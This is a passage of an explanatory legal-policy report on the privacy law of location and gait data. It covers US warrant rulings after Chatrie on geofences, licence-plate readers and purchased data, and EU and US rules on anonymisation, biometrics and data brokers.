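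It is also unclear whether a geofence warrant can be valid. Probable cause normally concerns a particular person or place, while a geofence covers everyone nearby. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, called such warrants unconstitutional general warrants. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, citing *Chatrie*, said the same of tower dumps. If other courts agree, police will be unable to use these searches even with a judge's approval, except perhaps in emergencies, for which the Supreme Court kept its usual exception.

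Since Google now keeps these histories on users' phones, the ruling matters most for other companies. NC Criminal Law cites Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and which sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them. Police would now normally need a warrant to demand those records.

### Number-plate readers

Number-plate readers have become the main test of how far *Chatrie* reaches. These are some of the cases that courts have considered since 2025.

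| Case | What police did without a warrant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Riley*, California | Obtained four photographs of a car from each of two cities | Not a search |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma | Obtained more than 50 sightings of a car over a month | Unconstitutional search |
| A federal case in Alabama | Queried a plate database to track a suspect | No violation |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Ran a network of 176 cameras | Suit dismissed, now on appeal |
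| *Sturdivant*, Ohio | Searched two databases for a car without knowing its plate | No expectation of privacy, now on appeal |

*Kyle* is the exception. In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy near Tulsa looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock Safety's database, mainly because it had a California plate. The deputy then stopped the car, questioned Kyle about the trips and found methamphetamine. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision* that Hill objected to police being able to catalogue anyone's whereabouts over a long period and use them for any purpose. It made no difference to Hill that the car was on a public road, since phones also move around in public.

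The judge in *Riley* had looked at how much information police actually collected and found that eight photographs couldn't reveal the suspect's religion, politics or relationships (ruling quoted in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"*, 2026). In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning, saying that the cameras provide only snapshots and that a court "may not speculate" about what Flock might be able to do later (Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, 2026).

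The judges therefore disagree about whether to assess the records police obtained or the system that produced them. The majority in *Chatrie* looked at the system and worried about the database behind the two hours of data. A lawyer for the drivers suing Norfolk told The Record that courts should treat plate readers the same way. The Court said in *Carpenter* that its rules must allow for more advanced systems already in use or development, which makes Lewis's refusal to look ahead less persuasive.

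But *Chatrie* also supports the argument that police don't need a warrant for plate-reader records. The majority distinguished an older case about following a car partly because that surveillance, unlike phone tracking, stayed on public roads. Plate readers also record cars only on roads, a difference from phone tracking that Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* emphasizes. Their records are also much less detailed. Norfolk's cameras logged one plaintiff 526 times in under five months (Schneier, 2025, *Flok License Plate Surveillance*), or about four times a day, compared with 720 times a day for Google's location data. Four sightings a day may still be enough to reveal a commute.

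The third-party doctrine may matter less here than in the phone cases, because drivers don't hand their data to Flock as customers. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* argues that Flock acts as the government's agent when a city hires it, so its data collection counts as the government's. If so, a court only needs to decide whether that collection or a later query is a search.

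Commentators disagree about where the courts are heading. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees them turning against warrantless plate searches, while Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that challengers have lost almost every case. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a suit against San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. The record still favours police, but these are mostly trial-court decisions, which don't bind other courts. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings would bind Alabama's federal judges, heard a plate-reader case in July. The Norfolk appeal goes to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case.

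Some cities are limiting police use of plate readers without a court ruling. Tokson reports that more than 80 have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for the readers, after cases in which officers used them to stalk women. Supporters cite studies suggesting that the cameras reduce car thefts.

### Data that an agency buys

The law is least settled when police buy location data, as customers of tools such as Webloc do, instead of demanding it. In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. The agency had searched such data for phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

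The agencies argue that nobody is forced to do anything. A broker offers the file to any customer, and courts have long allowed police to accept what a private party freely hands over. Kagan's opinion gives this some support, because it describes police as intruding on privacy when they "demand" the records. Elsewhere, though, it refers to police who "acquire" or "access" them, which would cover a purchase. The person's movements are exposed just as much by a purchase as by a demand, and any agency that could afford to buy the records could avoid a rule that applied only to demands.

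Gorsuch's property approach might protect bought data less. It relied partly on Google's promise to guard users' information and let them delete it, and the terms of a weather app that allow it to sell locations offer much less protection. The majority's comparison with a diary also fits bought data poorly, since hardly anyone consults a broker's record of their own movements, though *Carpenter* protects cell-site records, which nobody consults either. No court appears to have decided the question since *Chatrie*.

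Congress could decide by statute whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying records that they would need a court order to demand. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. Congress does not appear to have passed any law requiring a warrant for such purchases as of early December 2026. Montana adopted a state version in 2025, which generally requires its agencies to get a warrant or another form of court-supervised permission before they buy precise location data.

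A warrant rule for purchases of location data would also be hard to enforce. Courts usually apply the Fourth Amendment by excluding evidence from trial, and defence lawyers can't challenge a search they never hear about.

### Camera tracks and gait

No US court appears to have decided whether police need a warrant to track someone by gait across a camera network. The older cases favour police. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that people can't reasonably expect to keep their voice or face secret, because they constantly expose both to others. People expose their walk in the same way, so a detective who recognizes a suspect's limp in one security video has probably not carried out a search.

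Software that recognizes a person's gait across hundreds of cameras over several weeks is much closer to the Baltimore planes. It would even avoid one of the planes' weaknesses, because it could link a person's movements on different days by their gait instead of their home. *Carpenter*'s exception for security cameras was for conventional ones, and a court could reasonably decide that such a network isn't conventional. The software's accuracy may matter too. A system with many false matches doesn't produce a reliable record of anyone's life, but it would be odd if police needed a warrant only when their software worked well.

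The law is clearer when police use radio waves to recognize someone inside their home. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that using a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house was a search, even though the device revealed no intimate details. Police would very likely need a warrant to use WiFi signals to learn who was in a bedroom, but they might not need one in a café or a station.

### When a short or nameless record identifies someone

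Rules based on how long police tracked someone rest on the assumption that a short record reveals little. That was more reasonable when an analyst had to spend hours working out who a phone belonged to. In *Chatrie*, three of the nine phones examined at the second step went to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Phone 4471 was also easy to link to a name because of two places, a house and a school. The *Chatrie* records had no names, but an officer with an address register might have been able to find them without Google.

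This weakens the safeguard at the third step, because requiring a judge to approve the release of names protects people only if the earlier data don't already identify them. The Swiss experiment with AI agents used three weeks of positions, so it doesn't show how often two hours would be enough to identify someone. But it does suggest that judges should review a request before police receive the nameless traces.

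Combining records creates a similar problem for the plate-reader cases. The *Riley* judge found no sign that police could reconstruct the suspect's full movements from eight photographs, even with other sources. But eight known places and times might be enough to find the driver's phone in a purchased location file, and the phone's trace would then show where the driver went after parking. The match could fail, and the phone might not be in the file. If it worked, police could assemble a detailed record of the driver's movements through two steps that a court might approve separately.

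Police may not need a plate number to start a search. In *Sturdivant*, officers investigating robberies around Cleveland knew only the make, model and colour of the robber's car. They searched two databases and found a car that had been near several of the crimes (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). The trial judge held that the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the plate number because anyone could see it. That reasoning fits cases where police look up a known plate better than cases where they use software to find the car.

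*Chatrie* avoids these difficulties for phone location data by requiring a warrant no matter how short the record is. However, police must then go to a judge even for requests that would reveal almost nothing. A rule based on what software can infer would require warrants for fewer harmless requests, but officers would have to predict what a record might reveal, and the answer would change with each new model.

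### Germany's rule on analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with inference more directly in February 2023, when it ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg search and link their databases with analysis software. Hesse was already using a system from the US company Palantir. The judges held that analysing data can intrude on people's rights separately from collecting it, because software can produce new knowledge about someone from records police obtained lawfully for other reasons.

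How serious the intrusion is depends on the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis. The court warned in particular about self-learning systems, whose conclusions may be hard for people to trace. For the most intrusive analysis, police need specific signs of a danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. Under the same reasoning, police who lawfully held a file of nameless traces would need a separate legal basis to use software to identify the people who left them, though the case didn't concern purchased location data.

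## When privacy and biometric law covers a trace or a gait

Warrant rules limit what police may do with movement records, while companies that collect, analyse or sell them are limited mainly by privacy law. In the EU, the GDPR applies only if the records are personal data. In the United States, the rules depend on the state, the kind of data and sometimes the buyer's country.

### The GDPR test and a nameless trace

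The GDPR's test for anonymity comes from Recital 26, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret the law. Data are personal if someone is reasonably likely to identify the person behind them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. According to the EDPB, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a company can disregard a means of identification if it is impossible in practice, takes disproportionate time, money and labour, or is illegal.

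None of these exceptions would help a company that sells phone 4471's trace. Looking up who lives at a house and who works at a school is possible and usually legal. The company could make buyers promise not to identify anyone, but the EDPB doesn't treat a contract as a legal prohibition, since the parties can change or ignore it. A buyer without the necessary skills could hire someone who has them, which also counts. The effort is hard to call disproportionate when an AI agent can make an attempt in 17 minutes for $2.24. Thees and colleagues argue that figures like these strengthen the case for treating location data as personal.

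However, 4471's trace was personal data before AI agents existed, because it so easily reveals the person's home and workplace. Faster identification matters more for borderline data. Suppose a bike-hire company published its customers' trips in 2019 with no code linking trips by the same rider. It might reasonably have concluded that nobody would spend the hours needed to group the trips by rider and look for names. If software can now do that quickly, the data become personal again, and the company is accountable for anything it does with them from then on. It would need a legal basis to keep the file online and would probably have to take it down.

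The company couldn't recall the copies that others had downloaded. Each organization with a copy would have its own duties if the GDPR applied to it, but it might not know that anything had changed. The EDPB recommends rechecking anonymized data from time to time. But it doesn't expect organizations that relied on the 2014 opinion to reassess old datasets because of the new guidelines, and many of them may not do so.

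If identification works on even a few people in a file, the whole file counts as personal data unless the company handles their records separately. But identification only counts if the attacker can tell correct results from guesses. In one of the draft's examples, software correctly infers one employee's salary, but nobody can tell whose, so the inference doesn't count. Krumm's list of names, which was 5% correct, might have failed this test. The Swiss agents' list, with 18 of 19 names correct, would probably pass.

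The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation could still change, since the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

### Personal data for one company but not another

The same record can be personal data for the company that collected it and anonymous for a company that receives it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

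The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymized data aren't always personal data for everyone who holds them. If pseudonymization prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to inform people about who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them. The Court set aside the lower court's decision, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back.

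The ruling probably helps buyers of location data less than it helps a consultancy reading comments about a bank. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that Deloitte had to be unable to identify the commenters by other means, including by cross-checking the comments against other information. Cross-checking is likely to be easier with a location trace, which usually includes the person's home, than with a comment on a bank's valuation, which may contain nothing to check.

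The EDPB also reads the case law to mean that data are personal for a seller who can't identify anyone, if the seller is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the main addition, quoted in PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, information is "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because someone else can identify the person. The proposal also says that data wouldn't become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify people.

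That second sentence matters most for location brokers. A broker could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no means of identifying anyone, even while it sells traces to firms that specialize in identification. This argument would be weak if the broker could identify people itself by running an AI agent. As identification gets cheaper, fewer companies can credibly claim they can't do it, so the two definitions differ less in practice.

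Supporters see the change as a way to write *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR and to spare companies the full obligations for coded data they can't decode. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes regulators for already stretching the GDPR into a "law of everything". When the member states dropped the new definition, the Swedish business federation said the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

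The regulators objected that the proposal went beyond what the Court had decided. In a joint statement, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject it because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the proposal's removal from the member states' text. The objection is persuasive for location data because the proposal would have made it easier for brokers to avoid responsibility when their customers foreseeably identified people.

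The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It added an amendment on pseudonymization. An April draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would have moved part of Recital 26 into the GDPR's binding text and required the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymization stops others from identifying people.

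The European Parliament hadn't settled its position when White's article appeared on 22 October. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's GDPR and ePrivacy provisions for its *Ranking* (2026). The current definition and the Court's reading of it remain in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### When a walk is biometric data

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Ordinary video of someone walking through a station is personal data if they are identifiable, but it isn't biometric data. If software computes an embedding from the video to recognize their walk, that embedding is normally biometric data.

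Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A shop or station could hardly get explicit consent from everyone who walks past. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which allows biometric identification only when it is strictly necessary and the law authorizes it. Article 9 also protects a clinic's measurements of a patient's steps, because they are health data, even if the clinic isn't trying to identify anyone.

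The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy that would settle whether embeddings "allow" unique identification, so an operator might argue that those from a poor system don't. FarSight, for example, missed about three-quarters of people by gait when its threshold kept false positives to 1%. The argument seems weak, because FarSight still identified the other quarter.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU AI Act has a broader definition of biometric data that doesn't require the data to allow unique identification. Recital 15 lists gait among the features that a biometric identification system might use. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

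Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned police from using such systems live in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

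Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing the use, and police may search only for specific people. They need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours.

The ban doesn't cover a shopping centre that runs a live gait search for its own purposes, though Article 9 of the GDPR would. It also doesn't cover police searches of recorded video. The Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk and requires approval for many searches of recorded footage. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators agreed a new timetable for high-risk systems in May (Legance, *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027. Until then, police who search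 recorded footage by gait have to follow data protection and national law, but not the Act's approval rule.

### Following someone without a name

The GDPR can cover an operator that follows an unnamed person from camera to camera. The EDPB considers distinguishing someone from others enough to identify them. Its earlier Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices address nearly the same case, in which a shop stores biometric templates to detect when a visitor returns or enters another area. Under the guidelines, the shop is trying to identify that person uniquely, so Article 9 applies from the start.

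Whether tracking software produces biometric data depends partly on which features it uses. Software that follows a red coat doesn't use a characteristic of the person's body or behaviour, so its output is probably not biometric data, though it may still be personal data. Veritone's Track software is harder to classify because it combines bodily features with clothing.

The AI Act is less clear, because its definition requires a reference database and the purpose of establishing someone's identity. Embeddings saved from the first camera are arguably such a database. But arguably the system never establishes who the person is and only recognizes that it has seen them before. If so, police could follow a stranger live across a city without breaching the ban, as long as they didn't try to match the person to a known identity.

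### How American statutes define gait

US states disagree about whether gait is biometric data at all.

| State law | Is gait covered? | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Not listed. The law covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry | Get written consent before collecting covered data, and never sell them |
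| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, if "gait patterns or rhythms" contain identifying information and the company uses or intends to use them to establish identity | Tell people, and let them opt out of sale and limit some uses |
| Washington's 2017 biometric law | Not if the data come from video. Other sensors may be covered | Give notice and get consent, or offer a way to prevent commercial use, before enrolling someone in a database |
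| Washington My Health My Data Act (2023) | Yes, if gait patterns or rhythms contain identifying information | Get consent to collect more than a requested service needs, and separate signed permission to sell |

Illinois has the best-known biometric law, partly because people can sue for at least $1,000 when a company violates it negligently. The law probably doesn't cover a company that recognizes people only by their walk. It would apply if the company used a system like FarSight, because FarSight also scans faces.

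Washington's 2023 health privacy law counts biometric data as health data even when they have nothing to do with illness, so it could cover WiFi identification in a café. Washington's and California's laws are less clear than the GDPR about people a system recognizes but can't name, because their definitions of biometric data depend on whether the data identify a person or help establish their identity. None of these four laws directly restricts police departments.

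### State limits on selling location

In California, companies may sell a person's precise location, meaning one accurate to within 564 metres, until that person tells them to stop. Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of locations accurate to within 1,750 feet (533 metres), even with the person's consent. Oregon's ban took effect in January 2026, and Maryland's law has applied to companies' processing of data since April 2026. Maryland also forbids companies from collecting precise locations unless they strictly need them for something the customer requested.

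Both states exempt de-identified data, so these bans depend partly on identifiability. Removing names isn't enough, because data that someone could reasonably link to a person or that person's device doesn't count as de-identified. The seller must also commit publicly not to re-identify the data and must bind buyers by contract. A file that includes 4471's home shouldn't qualify as de-identified, but a broker that disagrees could keep selling the file until a regulator challenged it.

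### The bulk data rule

The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in effect since April 2025, prohibits brokers from selling large sets of sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to companies and people closely tied to them. The ban applies even if the data are "anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". It is meant to stop foreign governments from using Americans' data for spying, blackmail or tracking soldiers.

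The rule covers precise location data on more than 1,000 US devices within 12 months. It counts a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,000 metres, so rounding positions to 500-metre cells wouldn't exempt the data. In listed areas around sensitive government sites, the rule covers location data from any number of devices. It also covers biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people, including gait if a biometric system has enrolled it.

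A broker can still sell the same file to an American advertiser or to a police force in Hungary. If the buyer is foreign, the broker must get the buyer to promise not to resell the data to one of the six countries, and must report known or suspected violations. The rule is clear about which data it covers, but it relies partly on buyers' promises once the file leaves the United States.

### Orders against location brokers

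The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against location brokers under its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. It settled these four cases in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Final order | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, now Outlogic | April 2024 | Stop selling or sharing sensitive locations, and check that suppliers have people's consent |
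| InMarket | May 2024 | Stop selling or licensing any precise location data |
| Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel | January 2025 | Stop selling, sharing or using sensitive locations, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement |
| Mobilewalla | January 2025 | Stop selling sensitive locations, and stop keeping data from advertising auctions for other purposes |

X-Mode and InMarket also had to delete the location data they had already collected unless they obtained people's consent, de-identified the data, or made it non-sensitive. The last two options let the companies keep old data by altering it, much like the exemptions in the state bans.

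Lists of sensitive places, which typically include clinics, places of worship and schools, protect some information about where people go but don't reliably stop a buyer from identifying someone. Removing these places from the data would hide 4471's workplace, but an accountant's home and office could both stay in the file. The Mobilewalla order is stronger here because it also covers data that reveal someone's private home.

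There is no good public evidence that the trade in location data shrank after these orders. The orders bind only the named companies, and nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measure of the market. In November 2026, Bloomberg described Webloc as receiving hourly updates, so at least one large source of supply remained. That doesn't rule out a decline elsewhere. Apple's tracking controls also make location data harder to get, so even a measured decline wouldn't show that the orders caused it.

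### Fines for phone carriers

In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, fined the largest US carriers nearly $200 million. The fines were about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint, which was by then part of T-Mobile. The carriers had sold access to customers' locations to intermediaries, which resold it, and had relied on other companies to get customers' consent. A Missouri sheriff had used one such service to locate people without proper authorization.

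The carriers had wound down the programmes by 2019, after press reports. The FCC fined them later, so the fines can't have been the reason that trade ended.

The carriers argued that the FCC had denied them their constitutional right to a jury. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine in 2025, while two others upheld the fines against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the dispute in June 2026. It was about how the FCC may impose fines, not whether carriers must protect their customers' locations, a duty that comes from the Communications Act. Procedure still affects how well that duty works, since a carrier has less to fear from a fine if the government must first win a jury trial to collect it.

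### Should the rules depend on identifiability?

Some of these rules apply only if a record is identifiable, while others restrict what companies do with it regardless of how they label it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, one of the latter, generally requires consent before an app reads information from a phone, unless the app needs it to provide the service. This applies whether or not the information is personal data. The Council's October position would add exceptions, such as for measuring audiences and keeping devices secure.

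| Rule | What it restricts | Could a seller avoid it by anonymizing the data? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Almost any use of personal data | Yes, if identification is no longer reasonably likely |
| Maryland and Oregon bans | Sale of precise locations | Yes, if the data meet the state's test for de-identification |
| US bulk data rule | Sales to six countries and people tied to them | No |
| ePrivacy Directive | Reading information from a phone | No, because the rule applies before the seller has the data |

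An identifiability test lets companies publish harmless statistics. A transport operator can report how busy its routes are without asking every passenger for consent. The test also becomes stricter as AI improves, without a new law. But a company judges its own data first and may profit from calling them anonymous. A regulator who disagrees has to show that identification is realistic, and by then buyers may already have copies.

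Rules that restrict collection or sale avoid that argument. To enforce the bulk data rule, a regulator needs to show what the file contained and who bought it, not whether anyone could have named the people in it. But such rules can also block harmless uses. A broker couldn't sell a university in Beijing a file of locations accurate to 900 metres, even if the file was useless for naming most people and valuable for studying an epidemic.

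Restricting the collection or sale of detailed traces seems safer than relying on a test of identifiability, because the traces are so hard to anonymize and cannot be recalled once released. A test of identifiability interferes less with useful work on totals over large groups. Detailed traces need both kinds of rule, because a ban on sale does little once a file has leaked, while the GDPR's duties apply to each new holder the law covers.
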